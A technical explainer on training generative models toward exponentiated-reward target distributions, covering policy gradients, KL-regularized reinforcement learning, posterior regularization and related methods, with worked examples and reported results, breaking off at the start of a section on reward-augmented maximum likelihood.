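# Training toward exponentiated-reward targets before large language models: reward-augmented maximum likelihood, posterior regularization, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and policy distillation

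## What is the difference between maximizing a reward and matching a target?

A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce, such as every possible translation of a sentence. If each output also has a numerical score, called its reward, developers can use the scores to train the model in two ways. Reward maximization adjusts the model to make its average reward as high as possible. Distribution matching adjusts the model to bring its probabilities closer to those of a target distribution over outputs.

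Between 2010 and 2018, researchers in several areas of machine learning used targets in which an output's probability grows exponentially with its reward. They applied these targets to translation, speech recognition, control problems, Atari games and the hidden grammatical structure of text. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) later treated reward maximization and distribution matching as two paradigms for adapting a language model. They also proved that reward maximization with a common penalty term is a form of distribution matching.

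### Sequence models and maximum likelihood

A sequence model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, depending on the input x and on the tokens already in place. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

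The standard way to train such a model is maximum likelihood. The training data pair each input with a reference output that a person provided, and training raises the log probability that the model assigns to that output. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the loss has one term per token, which measures how probable the correct next token was given the correct previous ones. This never requires sampling from the model, which keeps compute low and training stable.

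Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described two faults in the procedure. One is that maximum likelihood doesn't take into account the score by which people judge the result. For translation this was usually BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation overlaps with reference translations in short word sequences. A translation with one wrong preposition and a string of random words have very different BLEU scores, but the likelihood objective treats all incorrect outputs as equally wrong, as Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, put this in terms of rewards, with maximum likelihood corresponding to a reward of 1 for an exact copy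 of the reference output and minus infinity for everything else.

The other fault is exposure bias. During training the model always continues from a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. An early mistake can lead to a situation unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes become more likely. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) replaced some of the correct previous tokens with the model's own during training, rarely at first and more often later. This raised BLEU on image captioning from 28.8 to 30.6, while feeding the model its own tokens from the start lowered it to 11.2. Replacing correct tokens with random ones gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain probably came from noise alone.

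Scheduled sampling can teach a model to repeat words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next training label is still "walk". The method also keeps the token-by-token loss, so training still doesn't take the score into account. *COMO* (2026), a paper on recognizing molecules in images, still lists this as a limitation of scheduled sampling.

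*Generalization in Generation* (2019) attributes exposure bias to a problem of generalization rather than to maximum likelihood. People want a model to handle sequences it has never seen, and the usual likelihood tests do not measure whether it can. The disagreement seems to be more about the cause than the remedy, since the same paper also uses a reward in training. A similar problem occurs in distillation, where a small "student" language model learns from a larger "teacher". A student trained only on the teacher's text may do badly when it continues its own. One remedy is to have the teacher score the student's text, but Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that the teacher's predictions may be unreliable on that text too.

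### Expected reward and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning offers a way to address both faults at once. Its objective is the expected reward, the average of r(y) over outputs that the model itself produces:

E_p[r] = Σ_y p(y) r(y)

BLEU has no useful derivative, and the sum runs over far too many outputs to compute. The policy gradient gets around both obstacles. Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

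∇E_p[r] = Σ_y r(y) ∇p(y) = E_p[ r(y) ∇log p(y) ]

The gradient uses the reward only as a number, so only the model's probabilities need to be differentiable. In practice, one samples an output from the model, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the output more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from r(y) leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the sampled estimate much less noisy. If the baseline is the average reward, the updates make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

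Maximizing a reward is difficult from a random initialization because the model almost never produces a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which makes at least 10⁴⁰ possible sentences, and they could not get the plain policy gradient to converge from such a start. Their method, MIXER, began with maximum likelihood and then switched to the policy gradient gradually, starting at the end of each sentence and moving backwards two or three words at a time.

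On German–English translation, MIXER reached 20.7 BLEU, against 17.7 for maximum likelihood. A method much like scheduled sampling, which uses no reward, reached 20.1, about four fifths of MIXER's gain. But in summarization, the reward-free method fell slightly below maximum likelihood on ROUGE-2 (12.2 against 13.0), while MIXER rose to 16.2. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the summary. The choice of score to train on also mattered, because summaries from the model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU of only 5.8, lower than the 8.2 of maximum likelihood. All these scores come from small recurrent networks of 2015 and are useful only for comparing the methods.

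If one output has the highest reward, a model maximizes expected reward by producing that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it comes from the objective itself and would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. They concede that there is a case for needing only one good output, as in translation, but argue that a full distribution lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that methods that compare many candidates can improve on the single most probable output, which is often poor.

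### Entropy, divergence and the exponentiated-reward target

An alternative uses two quantities. The first is entropy, H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y), which measures how spread out a distribution p is. Entropy is zero when one output has all the probability, and log n when n outputs share it equally.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the order of its arguments. With q for the target and p for the model:

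- forward KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y)/p(y) ), an average over samples from the target
- reverse KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ), an average over samples from the model

Minimizing forward KL is maximum likelihood on samples from the target q, because only the term −E_q[log p(y)] depends on the model p. Ordinary maximum likelihood is the case where the target puts all its probability on the reference output. Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, p = q, if the model can represent the target exactly, but otherwise their minima generally differ.

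The exponentiated-reward target is

q(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z,  where Z = Σ_y p₀(y) exp( r(y)/τ )

Here p₀ is the base distribution that the exponentiated reward reweights. It can be uniform over strings, the current model, or a fixed pretrained model. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The temperature τ sets how sharply the target favours high reward. If one output's reward exceeds another's by d, the target multiplies the ratio of their base probabilities by exp(d/τ). Norouzi and colleagues use a uniform base and call q the exponentiated payoff distribution. Their method, reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML), minimizes the forward KL to q.

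### Why regularized reward maximization is already distribution matching

Suppose that a developer maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, E_p[r] − τ KL(p‖p₀). The definition of the target gives log q(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/τ − log Z. Putting this into the reverse KL,

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ log p(y) − log p₀(y) − r(y)/τ + log Z ]
 = KL(p‖p₀) − E_p[r]/τ + log Z

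and after multiplying by τ and rearranging,

E_p[r] − τ KL(p‖p₀) = τ log Z − τ KL(p‖q)

The term τ log Z does not depend on the model, so raising the penalized reward is the same as lowering the reverse KL to q. The best possible value of the penalized reward is τ log Z, reached at p = q. Dymetman (2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*) points out that the equivalence also holds within any restricted family of models, even if no model in the family can fit the target.

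Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning is KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a uniform base distribution p₀. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that −KL(p‖p₀) equals H(p) plus the average of log p₀(y) under p. When p₀ is uniform, that average is a constant, so the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus.

The penalty involves the model's own probabilities, which adds a term to its gradient, but Korbak, Dymetman and their co-authors showed that this term averages to zero. An ordinary policy gradient therefore works, with r(y) − τ log( p(y)/p₀(y) ) in place of the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret p₀ as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and q as the Bayesian posterior. In their view, this separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it, and either step can go wrong independently of the other.

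Matching the target becomes pure reward maximization in the limit as the temperature τ goes to 0. The target depends on r and τ only through the ratio r/τ, so lowering the temperature has the same effect as scaling up the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the limit in terms of reward scale, with ordinary reinforcement learning recovered as the rewards become infinitely large.

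### A worked example

Suppose three possible outputs, A, B and C, have rewards 1, 1 and 0, and τ is 0.5. The exponentiated rewards are e² ≈ 7.39 for A and B, and 1 for C. With a uniform base, the target probabilities are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. With a base of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, they are about 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. Because A and B have the same reward, their base probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, and A remains 7 times as likely as B.

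For the second base, the identity makes it possible to compare any candidate distribution with the target. The maximum, τ log Z, is 0.905.

| Candidate | A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from the base | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base itself | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.822 |
| Always B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.303 | −0.151 |
| A and B equally | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
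| The base without C | 0.875, 0.125, 0 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.888 |
| The target | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.967 | 0.124 | 0.905 |

Pure reward maximization compares candidates only by expected reward, and four candidates in that column tie at 1. The objective does not depend on how A and B share the probability, so their final split depends on the starting point and the path taken during optimization. Consider a model with one adjustable score per output, which a softmax (exponentiation followed by normalization) turns into probabilities. Starting from the base, the gradient of expected reward is 0.14 for A's score and 0.02 for B's, so A's score rises faster and the ratio of A's probability to B's grows beyond 7 to 1. Once C's probability reaches zero, the gradient is zero for any split between A and B.

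The penalty removes this freedom. If the model's probabilities had drifted to 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, the penalized reward would be about 0.85 for A and 1.35 for B, and training would raise B's probability again. At the target, all three outputs have the same penalized reward, 0.905, so the expected gradient is zero.

Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces C's share to about one in 90,000 and leaves A and B at almost exactly 0.875 and 0.125. Dymetman proves more generally that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the target approaches the base distribution restricted to the successful outputs, with their ratios intact, as τ goes to 0. The objective favors these ratios at every positive τ, but at τ = 0 the penalty disappears and all distributions that always succeed score equally.

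Whether the penalty "prevents collapse" depends on what collapse means. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it does, because the target gives a positive probability to every output if the base does. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is often the cause of collapse. At τ = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 makes one output about 22,000 times as probable as another with the same base probability. When rewards are equal, no choice of τ makes an output that was rare in the base more probable relative to the others, as with B here. The first argument is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter, so the second seems more relevant in practice.

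### Where the target and the samples come from

The identity doesn't specify how to obtain q or whose outputs to use in training. The target can stay fixed during training, or it can move, meaning that the training procedure recomputes it from the current model. Huang and colleagues use this distinction to classify today's language-model training, with pretraining and distillation using fixed targets and reinforcement learning using moving ones.

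*Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) reweighted the probabilities a model assigned to hidden variables to satisfy constraints, such as every sentence having a verb. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) trained a network to copy a game-playing agent, using the agent's estimates of future reward for each action.

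| Line of work | Where the target comes from | Fixed or moving | Who supplies the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior regularization (Ganchev and colleagues) | The model's current distribution over hidden variables, times an exponentiated penalty for violating constraints | Moving: recomputed in every round | Nobody; exact inference gives the averages |
| Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (Norouzi and colleagues) | Exponentiated similarity to the reference output, on a uniform base | Fixed | The target, through random edits of the reference output |
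| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (Levine) | Exponentiated total reward of a sequence of actions | Fixed by the reward and the environment, though the learner's estimate of it changes | The model, by acting |
| Policy distillation (Rusu and colleagues) | Softmax of a trained teacher's action values, divided by τ | Fixed | The teacher, by playing |

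## How does posterior regularization turn constraints into a target?

Statistical models use hidden variables to represent structure that isn't marked in the text, such as which words are nouns or verbs, or which words correspond in a pair of translated sentences. Such a model, with parameters θ, gives a joint probability p_θ(x, y) to the observed text x and the hidden variables y. Training chooses θ to make the text as probable as possible, summed over all values of y. The model's posterior, p_θ(y | x), is the probability of each hidden structure given the text.

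This objective rewards a model only for predicting the text, so the hidden variables can end up capturing something other than what the developers intended. This happens in word alignment, where a model produces a translation one word at a time, each time picking a source word and translating it. Graça, Ganchev and Taskar (2010), in *Learning Tractable Word Alignment Models with Complex Constraints*, describe a "garbage collector effect", in which rare source words attract many unrelated words of the translation. A common source word has to divide its translation probability among the many words it pairs with across the corpus, but a rare one occurs in only a few sentences, so the model can use it to account for leftover words there and lose little elsewhere. This raises the likelihood but makes the alignments worse. On English–French parliamentary text, their model broke the one-to-one pattern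 in 22% of its links, when the correct figure was about 2%.

Building the missing knowledge into the model often takes too much computation. These researchers used hidden Markov models, in which each hidden variable depends directly only on the one before it. That restriction lets the forward-backward algorithm sum over every hidden sequence efficiently. A rule such as "every sentence has a verb" breaks the restriction, because the tag at one position then depends on the tags at all the others. Posterior regularization, which Ganchev and colleagues set out in full in 2010, leaves the model as it is and applies the rule to a separate distribution q over the hidden variables, which serves as the target.

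### From a constraint to a target

A user writes the constraint with features φ(x, y), which are numbers computed from the text and a hidden structure, and a bound b on their average. The allowed distributions form the set

Q = { q : E_q[φ(x, y)] ≤ b }

For "at least one verb", φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. Training then maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − KL(Q‖p_θ),  where KL(Q‖p_θ) = min over q in Q of KL( q(y) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

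and L(θ) is the log-likelihood of the text. The penalty is zero when the posterior already lies in Q. At the other extreme, if Q contains only the distribution that puts all its probability on one labelling y*, the objective becomes log p_θ(x) + log p_θ(y* | x) = log p_θ(x, y*), which is supervised training on that labelling. Constraints therefore cover the range between having no labels and having all of them.

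To find the best q, one attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and minimizes KL(q‖p_θ) + λ(E_q[φ] − b). Up to constants, this is KL-regularized reward maximization with −φ as the reward, the posterior as the base distribution and 1/λ as the temperature. The solution is the exponentiated-reward target

q*(y) = p_θ(y | x) exp( −λ·φ(x, y) ) / Z(λ)

With several constraints, λ·φ is a sum with one multiplier for each. Putting q* back into the expression leaves a function of λ alone, the dual problem:

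maximize −b·λ − log Z(λ) over λ ≥ 0

The derivative of the dual is E_q[φ] − b, the amount by which q violates the constraint. The multiplier therefore grows until E_q[φ] equals b, or stays at zero if the posterior satisfied the constraint from the start. The dual has one unknown per constraint, whereas the original problem has one per possible hidden structure, and the number of structures grows exponentially with sentence length.

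Sometimes no distribution can satisfy all the constraints, or a user doesn't want to enforce them fully. For these cases, Ganchev and colleagues also give a version that penalizes each unit of violation by σ. With a single constraint, the dual problem stays the same except that λ can't exceed σ.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.2 to the taggings of a sentence that contain a verb, and the constraint requires at least 0.6. Here φ is −1 for a tagging with a verb and 0 otherwise, and b is −0.6. The odds of having a verb must rise sixfold, from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Since exp(−λφ) multiplies those odds by e^λ, the multiplier λ is ln 6, or about 1.79.

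The normalizer Z is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 = 2, so every tagging with a verb becomes 6/2 = 3 times as probable, and every tagging without one becomes half as probable. The dual value, 0.6 × 1.79 − ln 2 ≈ 0.38, equals KL(q*‖p_θ), as it should at the optimum.

The multiplier is an inverse temperature, and the calculation produces it from the constraint, so nobody has to tune it. It also changes whenever the model does, because the posterior is the base of the target:

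| Model's probability of a verb | Factor needed in the odds | Multiplier λ | Temperature 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The reweighting weakens as the model gets closer to satisfying the constraint, and in the last row the target is the model's own posterior. A fixed temperature would keep pushing the probability of a verb towards 1 even after it had passed 0.6.

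### Why the projection is cheap

Researchers call the step from p_θ to q* a projection because q* is the point of Q closest to the posterior in KL divergence. The multiplier is useful only if one can compute averages under q*, and that depends on the features. If the posterior is a product of factors that each involve a few neighbouring variables, and φ is a sum of terms over the same groups of variables, then exp(−λ·φ) is also a product over those groups. The target q* then has the same structure as the model, so the same algorithm can compute averages under both. For a hidden Markov model with a feature that counts verbs, the only change is an extra factor e^λ wherever the tag is a verb.

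Ganchev and colleagues constrain the expected number of verbs in a sentence, because whether the sentence has any verb can't be written as a sum over positions. This is weaker than requiring a verb in every tagging. Suppose each of three words has an independent probability of 0.2 of being a verb, so the expected number of verbs is 0.6. Raising it to 1 takes a probability of 1/3 per word, which doubles the odds and makes λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The target now meets the constraint on average, but the probability of a tagging with no verb has only fallen from 0.51 to 0.30.

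### The training loop

The standard way of fitting a model with hidden variables is expectation maximization (EM). It works on a lower bound on the log-likelihood,

F(q, θ) = Σ_y q(y) log( p_θ(x, y) / q(y) ) = L(θ) − KL( q(y) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

The E-step holds θ fixed and chooses the best q, which is the posterior. The M-step holds q fixed and chooses the θ that maximizes E_q[log p_θ(x, y)]. This is maximum likelihood with q filling in the hidden variables, and for a hidden Markov model it only requires counting and normalizing.

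Posterior regularization changes the E-step alone, by restricting the choice to q in Q. Since J(θ) is the highest value of F(q, θ) that any q in Q can reach, one full round gives

J(θ_t) = F(q_{t+1}, θ_t) ≤ F(q_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) ≤ F(q_{t+2}, θ_{t+1}) = J(θ_{t+1})

The first inequality holds because the M-step picks the best θ for q_{t+1}, and the second because the next E-step picks the best q for θ_{t+1}. So the objective never falls, even though the target changes in every round. The proof holds only if Q contains at least one distribution. Like ordinary EM, the procedure can get stuck at a local maximum.

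The trained model may not satisfy the constraint on new text. In that case, a user can project once more at test time and predict with q* instead of p_θ. The question of whether the benefit comes from the trained parameters or from this last projection arises again with neural networks.

### What the experiments found

For word alignment, Ganchev and colleagues trained on 100,000 English–French sentence pairs and compared the results with human annotations. One constraint limited each source word to at most one link on average. Computing with strictly one-to-one alignments would be intractable because summing over them is a hard counting problem, but the constraint in expectation needs only one multiplier per source word. Another constraint required two models, one for each translation direction, to have the same expected frequency for every link.

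Both constraints clearly improved precision and recall over ordinary EM, and projecting again at test time always helped further. The constraints also changed the learned parameters. The average entropy of a source word's translation probabilities was 2.0 to 2.6 bits with ordinary EM, but only 0.6 bits with the one-to-one constraint. The hidden Markov model has no parameter that represents "one-to-one", so training must have encoded the constraint in its translation table. Graça and colleagues extended the comparison to six language pairs, where the constrained model beat IBM Model 4, a more complex model that needs heuristic search, in 9 of 12 cases.

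Another experiment trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish without any parsed sentences in those languages. A parser links each word to a parent word, forming a tree. The researchers parsed the English side of translated sentence pairs, carried the links across using word alignments, and required the new parser to keep at least 90% of them on average. They chose the 90% threshold using unlabelled data. The comparison method filled in missing links at random to complete a tree, then trained on it as if it were correct. The researchers tested a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the sentence and its tree together, and a discriminative one, which only predicts the tree. The scores are the percentage of words with the correct parent. All rows but the first show results after training on 10,000 sentences.

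| Training | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, no links from English (best result) | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Generative, links completed at random | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Generative, posterior regularization | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Discriminative, links completed at random | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Discriminative, posterior regularization | 66.9 | 70.6 |

Most of the improvement over unsupervised training came from the English links themselves. For the generative model, the crude method provided 11.1 of the 12.4 points gained in Bulgarian and 26.5 of the 27.8 in Spanish. Treating the links as a soft constraint consistently added another 1.3 to 3.1 points, though each score comes from a single random sample of sentences.

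Part-of-speech induction, in which a model has to discover word categories, or tags, from plain text, shows that satisfying a constraint isn't enough. Most words belong to very few categories, but EM tends to spread each word over most of them. Ganchev and colleagues penalized a measure of this spread: for each word, the highest probability that each tag reaches at any of the word's occurrences, added up over the tags. Once a tag has a high probability at one occurrence of a word, giving it the same probability at other occurrences adds no penalty. In three corpora, this method produced hidden states that carried more information about the true tags than those from either EM or a Bayesian method with a sparse prior on the parameters. The Bayesian method often scored best on the spread measure, yet its hidden states carried less information than EM's. Its prior encourages each tag to produce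 few words, which is a different property from each word having few tags.

Constraints also help less as the number of labels grows. To find noun phrases, the researchers trained one model on the current word and another on its neighbours, and required them to agree on unlabelled sentences. With 10 labelled sentences, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 78.2, against 73.2 for a single model without the constraint. With 200, both scored 89.6, and with 1,000 the constrained version was slightly worse, at 91.1 against 91.6.

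### Other ways to use the same constraints

Three other frameworks from the same years also train a model using expected features. Ganchev and colleagues showed that these three and posterior regularization all approximate the same Bayesian problem. Liang, Jordan and Klein formulated that problem in 2009. It treats the bound b as a noisy measurement of the features of the true hidden structure.

| Framework | What it adds to the log-likelihood | Computation |
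|---|---|---|
| Bayesian measurements | log E_p[ probability of measuring b given φ(x, y) ] | Intractable for almost all noise models |
| Generalized expectation criteria | −σ ‖E_p[φ] − b‖ | Gradient needs the covariance of model features and constraint features |
| Posterior regularization, with a price for violations | −min over q of { KL(q‖p_θ) + σ ‖E_q[φ] − b‖ } | Same algorithms as the original model |
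| Constraint-driven learning | The same, with q limited to a single labelling | Search for the best labelling |

Posterior regularization applies the constraint to a separate distribution q, so it can handle the constraint in one step and update the model's parameters in another. Generalized expectation criteria instead penalize the model's own averages directly. This seems more natural, since the model is what the user wants to improve, but the gradient then mixes the constraint features with the model's features, which usually squares the running time of the algorithm that sums over hidden sequences.

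Constraint-driven learning goes further and replaces q with its single most probable labelling, or with a uniform mix of the best few. It can handle constraints too complicated for exact averages because it only has to search for good labellings. But it discards the relative probabilities of the other labellings, which are the reason for matching a distribution. Ganchev and colleagues left open how much each successive approximation reduces accuracy.

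### Logic rules in neural networks

Exact projection requires a sum over all hidden structures or outputs, weighted by exp(−λ·φ). In a classifier with two classes, this sum has two terms, so the method carries over to neural networks easily. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, used it for film reviews with the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. At every step they projected the network's predictions to get a "teacher", then trained the network, the "student", on a mixture of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. Their teacher is

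q*(y | x) ∝ p_θ(y | x) exp( −C(1 − r(x, y)) )

where r is between 0 and 1 and measures how well label y satisfies the rule. Suppose that the network gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.3 of being positive, but gives the part after "but" a probability of 0.9. Under their formula, r is 0.95 for "positive" and 0.55 for "negative". They set C to 6, so the odds of "positive" rise by a factor of exp(6 × 0.4) ≈ 11, and the teacher's probability of "positive" is 0.83.

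The constraint requires the rule to hold completely, with a penalty C for violations. A softened rule never holds completely, so the multiplier rises to its cap, C. Someone therefore has to choose C, and with it the temperature, rather than compute it from a bound. The target keeps shifting probability toward outputs that satisfy the rule, however well the network already follows it.

On a standard set of film-review sentences, Hu and colleagues reported accuracies of 87.2% for the plain network, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the experiment with 100 random initializations, and most of the student's gain disappeared.

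| Average accuracy over 100 runs | All sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Trained on the teacher | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Plain network, projected at test time | 88.73 | 89.56 |
| Trained on the teacher and projected at test time | 88.77 | 89.13 |

The target was good, since projecting an ordinary network onto the rule at test time added 9 points on the relevant sentences. But training transferred little of this gain to the network. Such training should reduce KL(q*‖p_θ), yet its average on "A but B" sentences fell only from 0.27 to 0.26. Switching to ELMo word representations, which come from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, lowered it to 0.13 without using the rule. The transfer was probably small because every training sentence already had a correct label, so the rule added little information, as in the noun-phrase experiment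 with 1,000 sentences.

The student may also be unable to represent the target. Hu and colleagues applied their method to finding names in text, using rules about which tags can follow each other and about items in lists. The plain network had an F1 score of 89.55, the teacher 91.18, and the student only 89.93. The network chose each tag largely independently, so no setting of its parameters could fully reproduce rules that connect neighbouring tags. Projection was also harder in this task. The rules for neighbouring tags still allowed an exact sum, but the list rule required approximating the teacher by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one tag at a time given all the others.

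### Sampling in place of exact sums

In neural translation, the exact sum is infeasible to compute, because each word depends on all the earlier ones and the model doesn't split into small factors. The bounds are also hard to set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*, wanted to penalize translations that leave source words untranslated. The size of this penalty varies so much between sentences that they found no single bound that worked, and with loose bounds training often failed to converge.

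They dropped the set Q and wrote the target directly as

q(y | x) ∝ exp( γ·φ(x, y) )

with features for dictionary entries, phrase translations, coverage of the source sentence and length. The model's posterior no longer appears in the target, so the base distribution is uniform. For each sentence they sampled 80 candidate translations and normalized both the target and the model over those candidates only. The weights γ take the place of the multipliers, and gradient descent learns them together with the translation model.

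On Chinese–English translation, the original form of posterior regularization raised BLEU from 29.11 to 30.60 with dictionary and phrase features, while the new target reached 32.29 with the same features and 32.51 with all four kinds. These scores include a final step that uses the features to rerank candidate translations. Without reranking, the version with all four kinds still scored 31.96, so about five sixths of its gain over the baseline came from the translation model itself. The results on film reviews were quite different, perhaps because a dictionary contains information that a translation model hasn't fully learned from its sentence pairs.

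However, learning γ lets the target move towards whatever the model already does, because training lowers KL(q‖p) by adjusting both distributions. Only the likelihood of the reference translations keeps the two from converging to a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the target should ideally stay fixed, but they found the weights too hard to set by hand and got better translations from joint training.

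### Constraints as learned rewards

*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) connected these methods to reinforcement learning. It writes the projection as q*(x) ∝ p_θ(x) exp(αf(x)), where x is now a generated output and f(x) is higher when x satisfies the constraint better. Some reinforcement learning algorithms use the same KL-penalized reward to update an agent's policy, which is its probabilities for choosing actions. The old policy corresponds to p_θ, the new one to q* and the reward to f.

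Reinforcement learning also has methods for inferring an unknown reward from examples of good behaviour, and the correspondence makes them available for constraints. A user can then specify part of a constraint and learn the rest. Simply adjusting f to give high scores to samples from q* would be a mistake, because early in training those samples are poor. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning instead adjusts f to make the real data probable under q*. The gradient is

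α( E_data[∇f(x)] − E_q*[∇f(x)] )

which raises the scores of real examples and lowers those of samples from the target.

The average under q* is again intractable, so Hu and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the model and giving each sample an importance weight proportional to exp(αf(x)). They estimate the normalizer Z from the same samples. They note that the resulting estimate is biased for any finite number of samples but consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the number grows. If the model almost never produces the outputs that q* favours, a few samples carry nearly all the weight. Using the posterior as the base distribution helps because it keeps the target close to what the model already generates.

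One test was to redraw a photograph of a person in a new pose. The constraint compared body parts in the generated image with those in the true one, using a network that labels each pixel with a body part. With that network fixed after pretraining, the constraint barely changed structural similarity to the true image, from 0.676 to 0.679. When the network's training continued, similarity rose to 0.727, and people ranked these images best in 77% of 200 cases.

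This result supports learning the constraint more than it supports matching q*. The image generator produces samples but not their probabilities, which rules out the usual M-step. Hu and colleagues instead minimized the reverse KL, which has the same gradient at the current parameters as simply maximizing αf. They also learned the constraint from the generator's own samples instead of samples from q*, as in a generative adversarial network, where a generator and a critic train against each other. That still gave 0.716, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the exponentiated target.

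Their text experiment did use forward KL. The task was to fill gaps in sentences from film reviews, and the constraint scored how well one could recover the missing words from the completed sentence. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 30.30 to 28.69. Learning the constraint naively, from samples of q* alone, raised it to 31.27. In human rankings, the full method came first in 24% of cases and the base model in 19%, a much smaller difference than for images.

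### A separate network for the hidden variables

Li and Rush (2020) returned to hidden variables in *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*. Their model generates text describing a table of facts, such as a restaurant's name, price and location, and a hidden label on each stretch of text indicates which table entry it describes. The text generator conditions on all earlier words and labels, so neither its posterior over the labels nor the projection can be computed efficiently.

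Their replacement is a second network that produces q directly. They gave q a form with limited dependence between neighbouring segments, a semi-Markov conditional random field, which permits exact sampling, entropies and probabilities for individual segments. Gradient descent trains both networks to maximize

E_q[ log p_θ(text, labels) ] + H(q) − λR(q)

where R(q) measures violations, such as the probability that a phrase copied from the "name" entry has some other label. The first two terms equal L(θ) − KL(q‖p_θ), so this is the objective of Ganchev and colleagues with a price on violations. But q is now only the best distribution that the second network has found so far, and λ is a setting to tune. The proof that the objective never falls no longer applies, because gradient steps on sampled estimates take the place of exact maximization.

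On validation data for restaurant descriptions, a model with a soft constraint on its hidden labels had a BLEU of 72.93, compared with 69.10 for unconstrained labels, 69.36 for labels fixed in advance by matching words to table entries, and 70.81 for a model without labels. Li and Rush observed that fixed labels often force a wrong choice when two table entries have the same value. On test data, the soft constraint had a smaller advantage over the model without labels, 67.12 against 66.34. Its clearer benefit was control over the output, since the labels in the generated text covered every table entry, compared with 83% for fixed labels.

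Soft constraints work well here because the rule for matching text to entries is only a heuristic. It misses phrases such as "cheap" for a price below ten dollars, and a soft penalty allows the model to deviate from it. Other constraints have no exceptions, such as a requirement that quantities add up to a known total. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on the data distribution conditioned on such equations. As with rewards of 0 or 1, this is the exponentiated target in the limit of zero temperature. Across five image datasets and three scientific applications, the method always satisfied the constraints and generated better samples than other ways of imposing them.

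## How does reward-augmented maximum likelihood work?

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) trains a model by maximum likelihood on samples from a target distribution that spreads probability over the reference output and similar outputs. This target is fixed in advance, whereas posterior regularization recomputes its target in every round. Norouzi and colleagues developed RAML at Google for speech recognition and translation. Earlier attempts to train on a reward in such tasks had all started from a model already trained by maximum likelihood, but RAML works from a random initialization.

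### The target and the loss

Let y* be the reference output for an input x, and let r(y, y*) be a reward that measures how similar y is to y*. The target is the exponentiated payoff distribution

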